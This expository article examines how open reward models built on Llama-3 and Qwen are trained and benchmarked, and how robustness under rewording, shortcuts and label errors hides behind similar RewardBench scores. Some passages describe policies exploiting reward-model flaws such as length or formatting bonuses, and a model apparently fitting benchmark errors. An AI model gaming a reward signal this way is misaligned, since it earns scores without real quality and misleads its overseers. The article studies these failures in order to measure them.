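# Robustness of open reward models built on Llama-3 and Qwen, and what benchmark rankings hide

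## How a reward model is made from Llama-3 or Qwen, and what robustness means

A reward model is a language model retrained to score answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, and a higher number predicts that people will like the answer more. Chatbot developers rely on these scores because people cannot judge every answer a model produces in training. Many freely downloadable reward models are built on Meta's Llama-3 or Alibaba's Qwen, two series of open language models. The leading reward models finish within a few points of one another on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark for them. Yet the scores they give can change very differently when somebody rewords a question, changes the layout of an answer or misspells a few words. It is unsettled how much of this difference comes from the starting model and how much from what developers did to it afterwards.

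### What the scores are for

Most reward models are built for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate human contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn higher scores. Researchers call the model trained in this last step the policy.

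The reward model scores the policy's answers during that last stage, with no human grading. If it overrates long answers, the policy learns to write long answers.

Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data as a use.

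### From checkpoint to score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next (Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens). To make a reward model, developers take a saved copy of the network (a checkpoint) and replace the final layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the hidden state. They feed in the prompt and the answer together and usually take the number at the last token, where the network has processed the whole text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the default design. Ouyang's team built a reward model in much the same way in 2022, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters.

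The new layer has a few thousand weights, while the rest of the network has billions. Nearly everything a newly initialized reward model can detect in a text therefore comes from the Llama or Qwen checkpoint. This is the main reason to suspect that the choice of checkpoint has lasting effects.

Next comes training on preference pairs. A pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). The model scores each answer separately, and the margin *m* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The Bradley-Terry objective, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the margin into a probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer:

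P(chosen preferred) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(m)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.3 and the rejected one 0.8. The margin is 1.5, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to one minus the probability, so the misjudged pair has more than four times the effect of the correct one. Correct pairs still have some effect, because their loss approaches zero without reaching it.

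Adding 10 to both scores would not change the result of this calculation, so a Bradley-Terry score has meaning only in comparison with another score for the same prompt. Two reward models may also use quite different scales. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

Overfitting is a constant risk because preference data are expensive and training sets are therefore small. Ouyang's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs each time. When the team shuffled these pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass, so they kept all pairs from a prompt together in one training step. Lambert describes a single pass over the data as common practice, although Malik and colleagues found that more passes can help.

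The main alternative is a regression objective. Here annotators rate each answer on a fixed scale, and the loss is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the rating *s*:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

where r(x, y) is the score for prompt x and answer y. If annotators gave an answer 4 for helpfulness and the model predicts 3.2, the loss is 0.64. The number now has a meaning of its own, and developers can train one output per attribute. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained such models on five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

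Ratings and preferences carry different information. Wang's team at Nvidia collected both for the same answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A regression model trained on helpfulness ratings alone does not learn which of those two answers is better. A plain Bradley-Terry model learns this from preference labels, but those labels don't indicate whether both answers were good or both were poor.

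### Classifier and generative reward models

A model that outputs a number in this way is a classifier reward model, whichever of the two losses its developers used. A generative reward model keeps its next-token layer. It is given a prompt with the question, the candidate answers and instructions for judging them, and it writes a verdict, sometimes after a written comparison. A shortcut is to label the answers A and B and check which letter the model gives a higher probability as the next token. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a study of reworded benchmark items, scored generative models this way.

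The two types have different weak points. A classifier scores each answer alone, so the order of the answers cannot influence it. A generative judge usually takes both answers at once and may favour one position, so Wang and colleagues also trained theirs on copies of the data with the answers swapped. A judge's results also depend on the wording of its prompt. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts, one asking for the best of four answers and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reported results from whichever suited the model better.

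RewardBench also ranks chat models without a scoring layer. Their developers trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after DPO to its probability before, up to a constant factor and a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

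### Llama-3.x, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3 series. The largest model has 405 billion parameters, but open reward models mostly start from versions with 3, 8 or 70 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, comes in eight sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, and the number of languages and dialects rose from 29 to 119. Qwen2.5 models generated part of that training text. The pretrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters performs about as well as the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion, so reward models built on Qwen models of the same size can have rather different starting points.

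Both developers release each model in a pretrained version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training (post-training) to answer requests. Either can serve as the base model of a reward model, though the term "base" can be confusing because Qwen uses it only in the names of its pretrained versions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) records that two well-known reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, both start from instruction-tuned checkpoints. Wang and colleagues tried both versions of Llama-3.1-70B in early tests and found that the instruction-tuned one was a better starting point. A reward model built on an instruction-tuned version inherits the developer's post-training as well as the pretraining. For the smaller Qwen3 models, post-training included distillation, in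 which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

### RewardBench, the reference ranking

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models. Developers had previously tested reward models on held-out human preferences, where disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to about 60–70%. RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs of answers in four categories. In each pair, one answer is worse for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. A model is correct on a pair if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

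| Category | Pairs | Chosen against rejected answer | Pairs that move the overall score by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Good answer against a clearly weaker one | 14 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Good answer against a subtly wrong one, often a fluent reply to a slightly different prompt | 18 |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal against harmful help; for harmless prompts with alarming words, help against refusal | 30 |
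| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct against faulty solutions: 447 in maths, 984 in code | 36 in maths or 79 in code |

The last column follows from how the scores are averaged. Each category score is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, except in Reasoning, where the score is the mean of the maths and code shares. The overall score is the plain mean of the four categories, so one Chat pair counts about five and a half times as much as one code pair in the overall score.

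The 2024 RewardBench paper included a fifth category, test sets from older preference datasets, in its average at half weight. The public leaderboard later left this category out by default. Haoxiang-Wang pointed out in the leaderboard thread *Separate Scores* that the change raises the score of ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama-3 8B, from 89.0 to 90.8. A model's older and newer RewardBench scores can differ for this reason alone.

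By October 2024 the top models had similar average scores. Wang and colleagues reported 94.1 for their best model, built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and 93.8 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which starts from Google's Gemma 2. On Chat Hard, the category with the trickiest pairs, the same two models scored 85.7 and 91.4, a gap of nearly six points that does not show in their averages.

Wu and colleagues noticed that in all 447 maths pairs, the chosen solution gives its result in a typeset box, while the rejected one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". A model could choose the correct solution in every pair from the layout alone.

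### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use the word robustness for at least three properties of a reward model, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The most literal meaning of robustness is stability under rewording. Wu and colleagues take a preference pair, edit the prompt or the answers in a way that shouldn't change which answer is better, and check whether the model still ranks them the same way. In one of their examples, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". *Reward Auditor* (2025) imitates messy user input by adding stray spaces around punctuation, typing errors, or a meaningless username or web link after the instruction. Wu's team test the ranking and allow the scores to change, because few edits are completely neutral. For example, wrapping an answer in quotation marks makes it a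 little uglier, so a lower score may be fair as long as both answers in the pair are affected equally.

A robust reward model must be accurate on the original pairs as well as stable, because a model that gave every answer the same score would be stable but useless. It must also change its ranking when an edit alters the meaning, which Wu's team treat as a separate property, sensitivity.

A reward model may also have to judge content when the worse answer has the better style, which the adversarial items in Chat Hard test. In one set of 134 pairs, the rejected answer reads well but responds to a similar but different prompt. Lambert and colleagues report that Starling-RM-34B, a model from outside both families, chose correctly in 91.0% of the natural pairs from the same source but in only 31.3% of these pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. ArmoRM fell from 93.0% to 67.9%. Tests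 of rewording can miss this fault entirely, because a model that always picks the longer answer will usually make the same choice after a paraphrase, since the longer answer tends to stay longer.

The remaining property is robustness under optimisation, when a policy trains against the score or best-of-n sampling selects by it. Both procedures favour high-scoring answers, including those that the reward model overrates, and some of these are of kinds that no benchmark contains. To guard against this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of log(π / π₀) from each reward, where π is the probability that the policy gives to its answer and π₀ is the probability that the model gave to it before reinforcement learning. This penalty grows as the policy drifts further from its starting point.

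A reward model's reliability under optimisation also depends on the policy it is used with. Malik and colleagues found that results can fall sharply when the reward model and the policy are built from different base models, and that the reward model with the highest benchmark score may not produce the best policy. Measuring this reliability requires training or steering a policy and then judging the outcome. LMArena did this for its *preference proxy evaluations* by collecting human votes on models trained with different reward models. This takes far more resources than scoring a list of pairs, so such evidence is scarcer.

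### Whether the families differ at all

The first RewardBench table does not show whether Llama-3 makes better reward models than Qwen, because the models also differ in generation, training data and type. The top three entries, at 89.0, 85.7 and 83.6, were all built on Llama-3, while three Qwen chat models scored between 68 and 70. But the Qwen models belonged to the older 1.5 series, and Lambert and colleagues scored them with the DPO formula, whereas the top three were dedicated reward models.

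There is better reason to think that a reward model keeps some traits of its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency (roughly, achievement), while those built on Gemma favour words about communion (roughly, fellowship). The underlying instruction-tuned and pretrained models showed the same preferences. This makes it plausible that the model family also affects robustness, but it doesn't establish it, because the finding is about values and compares Llama with Gemma, not Qwen.

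A fair test would change only the base model and keep the preference data, objective and model size the same. Among released models, the Skywork-Reward-V2 series comes close, because its developers used one training pipeline for both Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 checkpoints. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses the 8-billion-parameter model from each family. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so size differs as well as family.

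Even a well-matched pair compares only one checkpoint from each family, and each family contains many. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from different post-trained versions within a single family differ in ability. A gap in robustness can be attributed to Llama or Qwen as a family only if it is larger than the gaps within each family.

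## Why equal accuracy can go with unequal sensitivity

Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A pair that a reward model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as one it gets right by 10, although an added comma could reverse the first result and hardly any edit would reverse the second. Accuracy on unedited pairs also doesn't measure how far an edit moves the scores. So two models can have the same accuracy on RewardBench but differ greatly in how often a rewording changes which answer they score higher.

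### Margins and noise

Two hypothetical reward models, A and B, each have normally distributed margins with mean μ = 1.476 and standard deviation 1. The share of margins above zero is Φ(μ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Φ(1.476) = 0.93, so both models are 93% accurate.

Someone now rewords every pair. The edit adds a random amount to each margin, independent of the margin itself, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the new margins have variance 1 + s² around the same mean, and

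accuracy after the edit = Φ(μ / √(1 + s²))

If s is 0.5 for model A and 1.5 for model B, A's accuracy falls to Φ(1.32), about 91%, and B's falls to Φ(0.82), about 79%. The edit changes A's choice on roughly 6% of pairs and B's on 19%. A developer who compared only their original scores would not have seen this difference.

Smaller margins have the same effect as larger noise. If we halve all of A's original margins and keep the noise at 0.5, accuracy still starts at 93% but falls to 85%.

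Random noise alone cannot lower accuracy below 50%, because Φ approaches one half as s grows. Wu and colleagues measured accuracies below 50% after some of their edits, so those edits must shift margins against the chosen answer. The formula then needs μ − b in place of μ, where b is the average shift. A shift of 2 with no random noise would leave either model at 30% accuracy.

Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores of several classifier reward models and found that few followed a bell curve. The percentages above therefore illustrate the mechanism but don't predict any particular model's result.

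Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can behave differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models for each task and model size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. This is a demanding test of agreement, since several of the 16 answers may be almost equally good. Still, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run, so the base model is worth checking when two equally accurate reward models behave differently.

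### Flips that cancel

Accuracy can also hide instability after an edit, because pairs that the edit corrects offset pairs that it spoils. The flip rate counts both kinds of change as a share of all pairs. Suppose a model ranks 930 of 1,000 pairs correctly. If an edit makes 50 pairs newly wrong and 20 newly right, accuracy falls from 93% to 90% and the flip rate is 7%. If it makes 35 wrong and 5 right, accuracy still falls to 90%, but the flip rate is 4%. The flip rate for this drop in accuracy could be anywhere from 3%, if no pair improves, to 17%, if all 70 wrong pairs turn right and 100 others turn wrong.

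Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, observed this cancelling in chat models. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions and asked each question many times. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, changed by at most a tenth of a point, but its chance of answering an individual question correctly rose or fell by 4.3 points on average. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, that chance fell by 19.7 points.

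These models were answering questions, not scoring answers, but two findings probably apply to reward models too. Questions on which a model was already unsure tended to move more, in no predictable direction, much as pairs with small margins would. The affected questions also differed from model to model, and the average correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. If reward models behave similarly, removing a standard list of fragile pairs won't fix a benchmark.

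### Confidence depends on the reward scale

A flip rate also misses some damage, since a margin can shrink from 3 to 0.1 without a flip. *Reward Auditor* uses a finer measure, the drop in the model's confidence, where confidence is the sigmoid of the margin. But reward models score on different scales, which makes these drops hard to compare across models.

If an edit lowers one model's margin from 0.3 to 0.1, its confidence falls from 0.574 to 0.525, or by about 0.05. If a second model's scores are exactly ten times as large, its margin falls from 3 to 1 and its confidence from 0.953 to 0.731, or by about 0.22. The two models rank every pair identically before and after the edit, but the second looks more than four times as fragile. If the scores were ten times larger still, the margin would fall from 30 to 10, but confidence would drop by less than 0.0001 because the sigmoid is almost flat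 there.

Errors in the training labels can change the scale of the reward margins. If 30% of labels are swapped at random, even an answer that everyone prefers is labeled "chosen" only 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest at a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, no matter how much better that answer is. The margin is still positive, so accuracy need not fall. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that with 30% of labels flipped, two small reward models kept about 89% to 95% of their accuracy, while the distribution of their confidence on RewardBench shifted.

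*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that label errors shrink every part of the score equally, which would be harmless. In its experiments, swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, though the paired effect size was medium (0.36). As the share of swapped labels rose to 50%, the signal for quality faded and the correlation between score and answer length grew from 0.16 to 0.39. Such a model should react more to edits that change length.

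Before comparing models, researchers need to put their scores on one scale, for instance by dividing each model's margins by their standard deviation on the unedited pairs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) normalise rewards in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for a related reason, since multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c². *Reward Auditor* divides the average fall in confidence by the standard deviation of the falls, but this removes differences of scale only for small margins, where the sigmoid is nearly linear.

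Raw scores are even harder to compare, because Bradley-Terry scores also contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Rewording the prompt may change that constant, so both answers' scores can change a lot while the margin between them stays the same.

### The sampling error of a benchmark score

Some differences between benchmark scores are just luck in the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger set of possible items. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is then

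√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 93% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, counting every pair equally, has a standard error of 0.47 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 92.1% to 93.9%. If two models scoring near 93% had been tested on separate sets of this size, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 1.3 points.

RewardBench gives all models the same pairs, however, so their scores can be compared with a paired test. Pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so much of the luck in which pairs were chosen affects both scores alike and cancels in the difference. Suppose two models score 93% and 92%. Only the higher-scoring model is right on 80 pairs, only the other is right on 50, and they agree on the rest. An unpaired test gives a gap of 1.0 ± 1.3 points, which is compatible with no difference. A paired test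 uses the difference on each pair and gives 1.0 ± 0.7 points, so the lead is probably real. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models.

Paired tests need item-level results, which leaderboards often leave out. A public dataset has these results for 188 models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

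The same test suits perturbation studies, where each original pair is the control for its edited version. The estimated drop in accuracy is more precise when fewer pairs flip. In the example of 1,000 pairs, a three-point drop has a margin of error of 1.6 points if 7% of pairs flip and 1.2 points if 4% do.

All these formulas assume that items are independent. RewardBench's 984 code pairs are 164 problems, each written in six programming languages, and a model that misjudges a problem in Java may well misjudge it in Go. Ten edits of one pair are related in the same way. Miller found that accounting for clusters of related items tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It also cites Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard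 errors 40% to 60% too small.

Rerunning a test can change a model's score. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, changing only the number of texts processed at once moved a strong reward model's accuracy from 76.4% to 77.6% on 985 prompts. The article suggests that such numerical noise affects models with small average margins more, but its own figures give this little support, because a weaker model whose average margin was less than a third as large moved by about as much.

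### Averages and ceilings

RewardBench weights its categories equally, which affects both the precision of the overall score and the ranks. If a model scores 93% in every category, the standard error of its overall score is about 0.54 points, compared with 0.47 if every pair counted equally. A model can also outrank a rival that gets more pairs right. For example, a model with 14 more correct Chat pairs than its rival but 40 fewer correct code pairs would rank higher.

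Averaging also affects a comparison between Llama and Qwen. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues report 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 78.4 for its Qwen3-8B counterpart. The benchmark weights its six domains equally, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. Two small domains, precise instruction following and Ties, contain 14% of the prompts but account for about 70% of the gap between the two models. Ties has questions with several correct answers. Unusually, its score also reflects whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

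Rankings become less stable as accuracy approaches 100%. A model with 95% accuracy gets only about 150 RewardBench pairs wrong, so the order of the leading models depends on which of these few pairs each one gets right. If some of those pairs are mislabeled, a better model can lose points for judging them correctly.

Researchers disagree about how common labelling mistakes are. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, for items where stronger models agree with the label less than weaker ones do. A panel of strong models checked the 200 most suspicious items and found 95% mislabelled. By contrast, in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students relabelled 50 RewardBench items that the study's ten best models often got wrong, and agreed with the official labels on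 98%.

The findings are compatible. Land and Bikel's 200 items are the worst of almost 21,000. Their panel of 114 models also included much stronger ones, whose disagreement with a label is better evidence that the label is wrong. A sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of several per cent, which would be enough to reorder models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

### Shortcuts that raise accuracy and lower robustness

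The noise considered so far is unrelated to the original score, but a shortcut links the two. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the better answer in the data without making it better, such as the typeset box around the result in every correct RewardBench maths solution.

Suppose a model's margin is the sum of a quality judgement, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a fixed bonus w for the answer with the box. In the original pairs, the chosen answer always gets the bonus, so accuracy is Φ(1 + w). Swapping the two formats gives the bonus to the rejected answer, and accuracy becomes Φ(1 − w).

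| Bonus for the box (w) | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with formats swapped | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |

All three models judge quality equally well, but the one that relies most on the box has both the highest benchmark score and the largest drop. When Wu and colleagues made this swap, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case.

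If preferred responses in the training data tend to share a surface feature, training encourages the reward model to give that feature a larger bonus, because this lowers the loss. Test pairs with the same pattern can't reveal this shortcut, because it leads the model to the right choice. *AceMath* (2024) mentions that length and detail may be another cue in the maths pairs, because people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed.

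A reward model can even fit a benchmark's errors. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. They suggest that test items may have been among its 40 million training pairs, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either would inflate the score of this model, which is the Llama model in the best-matched Llama–Qwen comparison among released models.

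### Reading stability beside accuracy

A model that scores every answer alike never flips, so a low flip rate doesn't prove that a model is good. At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues note that a model which had memorised the benchmark could score 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the edited ones.

Accuracy also limits the flip rate. If a model is right on 99% of pairs both before and after an edit, at most 2% can have flipped. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes this limit for multiple-choice tests in which researchers reorder the options. More accurate models still flipped less when the study measured accuracy and flips on separate questions, so the limit does not explain the whole relationship. Very low accuracy can also make a model look stable. Zhang and colleagues warn that this is partly why GPT-4.1 looks stable on one very hard exam, where it answers only 3.8% of the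 questions correctly.

A smaller accuracy drop does not always mean a more accurate reward model, as one of Wu and colleagues' results shows. They trained one reward model in the standard way and another with a regularisation term that pulls the scores of paraphrases together. On the Safety category, regularisation cut the average accuracy drop from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 78.9% on the original pairs and from 75.3% to 73.1% on the edited pairs.

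## What the released models were trained on and how they descend from one another

Most of the best-known open reward models descend from two 2024 models. The older, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, is a plain Bradley-Terry model. Several developers trained it further or attached new output layers to it. One of the resulting models, ArmoRM, supplied most of the labels for the second, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Another round of releases then built on Skywork's weights and dataset.

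*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these models on seven benchmarks. The RewardBench scores below come from that paper, except QRM's, which comes from Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), and GRM's, which comes from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024).

| Model | Starts from | Training data and labels | Objective | Special head or penalty | RewardBench |
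|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Preference 700K: about 700,000 pairs from eight sources, more than half labelled by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Bradley-Terry | – | 84.7 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Preference 700K | Bradley-Terry | Penalty on the hidden states | 87.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | FsfairX | OffsetBias: about 8,500 pairs, labelled by GPT-4 | Pairwise comparison | – | 89.0 |
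| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | FsfairX, frozen | Ratings from eight datasets, by people and GPT-4 among others; ten sets of pairs | Regression, then Bradley-Terry | 19 attribute scores and a gate | 90.4 |
| QRM-Llama3-8B | FsfairX, frozen | The same datasets as ArmoRM | Quantile regression, then Bradley-Terry | 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, and a gate | 91.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (v0.1) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81,973 pairs, 73% labelled by ArmoRM | Bradley-Terry | – | 92.5 |
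| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 77,000 of the same pairs | Bradley-Terry | – | 93.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Skywork v0.1 | HelpSteer2 ratings, by people; Skywork pairs for the gate | Regression on sampled scores | Mean and spread for each attribute, and a gate | 92.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Skywork v0.2 pairs; GPT-4o labelled how much better each chosen answer is | Pairwise loss weighted by that label | – | 95.1 |
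| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 ratings and preferences, by people | Regression and Bradley-Terry combined | – | 93.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 26 million pairs, checked by people and language models | Bradley-Terry | – | 93.7 |

ArmoRM, QRM and URM all start from an already trained reward model, though their developers' results tables list the base model only as an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 or Llama-3.1. QRM and OffsetBias start from FsfairX, which another team built, and URM starts from Skywork v0.1. ArmoRM also starts from FsfairX, but four of its five authors had co-written the paper behind that model. A second version of QRM, which scores 93.1, starts from a Skywork model.

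The cleanest comparison in the table is between GRM and FsfairX. GRM's developers used the same checkpoint and pairs as FsfairX and added only a training penalty, which raised the score from 84.7 to 87.0. A later GRM release scores 91.5, but Liu and colleagues list GRM among the models trained on Skywork's data, so the penalty may explain only part of that gain.

The OffsetBias dataset is small, and in each pair the rejected answer reads well but contains a specific error. According to *OffsetBias* (2024), adding these pairs to FsfairX's training data raised its Chat Hard score from 65.1 to 80.7 and lowered its Chat score from 99.4 to 97.2.

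### ArmoRM: 19 ratings and a gate

Converting ratings into preference labels discards information, because two answers rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two rated 2 and 3. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM to keep the ratings.

They removed FsfairX's scoring layer, froze the rest of the network and trained a new linear layer with 19 outputs, each predicting one kind of rating. Five kinds come from HelpSteer, which people rated, and five from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Another five concern code, and the remaining four include safety. They rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1. No dataset has all 19 kinds, so the loss for each example covers only the ratings that example has.

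Most of the predicted ratings rose with verbosity, which is itself one of the 19. The team therefore corrected each rating:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected rating had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Some correlation may remain on other kinds of answers.

A second small network, the gate, turns the 19 corrected ratings into one score. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 weights gᵢ, none negative, which add up to 1. The score for prompt x and answer y is

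R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y)

The team trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry objective on about a million preference pairs and left everything else fixed.

Suppose that only helpfulness and safety mattered. Answer A is rated 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and answer B is rated 0.4 and 0.9. For a harmless question, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, so A wins by 0.84 to 0.45. For a dangerous question, it might give weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so B wins by 0.80 to 0.42. B scores higher than A when the weight on helpfulness is below about 0.55.

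With this design, paraphrasing the prompt can change the result even if the ratings stay the same, because the gate sets the weights from the prompt alone. Editing an answer can change the result only through the ratings.

ArmoRM's scores also lie very close together. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of the internal workings of reward models, measured average margins of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for Skywork v0.2. With margins this small, even an edit that reverses ArmoRM's ranking hardly changes its confidence, so comparing models by raw confidence would make ArmoRM look almost unaffected by edits.

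The same study looked for the layer at which the difference between two answers' scores reaches half its final size. In Skywork v0.2 this happens about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM it happens earlier and varies more from pair to pair, which the study attributes to the gated head. But the two models also differ in Llama version and training data. FsfairX would be a better control because it has exactly the same layers as ArmoRM but an ordinary head.

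### QRM: a range of ratings

A single predicted rating can't distinguish an answer that everybody rates 0.5 from one that half the raters rate 0 and half rate 1. Dorka therefore replaced each of ArmoRM's 19 ratings with 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. For a quantile τ, a prediction q and an actual rating s, the loss is

τ · (s − q) if s ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − s) otherwise

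With τ = 0.9, a prediction that is 0.1 too low has a loss of 0.09, while one that is 0.1 too high has a loss of 0.01. The average loss is lowest when about 90% of ratings lie below the prediction. Dorka fitted 361 such regressions, one for each combination of attribute and quantile, on the hidden states of the frozen FsfairX network.

A gate like ArmoRM's then averages the attributes one quantile at a time, which removes some of the disagreement that the method is meant to keep. If the model predicts 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, with no uncertainty in either score, equal weights give 0.5 at every quantile. Dorka calls the result a mixture, but a true mixture would keep two peaks, at 0.1 and 0.9.

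QRM ranks responses by the mean of its final distribution, so on RewardBench it works much like ArmoRM. It scores 91.2, and Dorka reports 90.8 for ArmoRM. The 0.4-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either score, which is about 0.6. Dorka's table overstates QRM's gain over FsfairX, because the 83.6 listed for FsfairX includes RewardBench's old fifth category and QRM's score does not. On the other four categories FsfairX scores 84.7, which reduces the gain from 7.6 points to 6.5.

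### URM: a mean and a spread

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, made their head predict two numbers for each attribute, a mean μ and a standard deviation d. They tried two ways of training it on the human ratings in HelpSteer2. Maximum likelihood adjusts both numbers to make the actual rating s as probable as possible under a normal distribution. The other method draws a random score from that distribution and applies the squared error to the draw. Averaged over many draws, the second loss is

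(μ − s)² + d²

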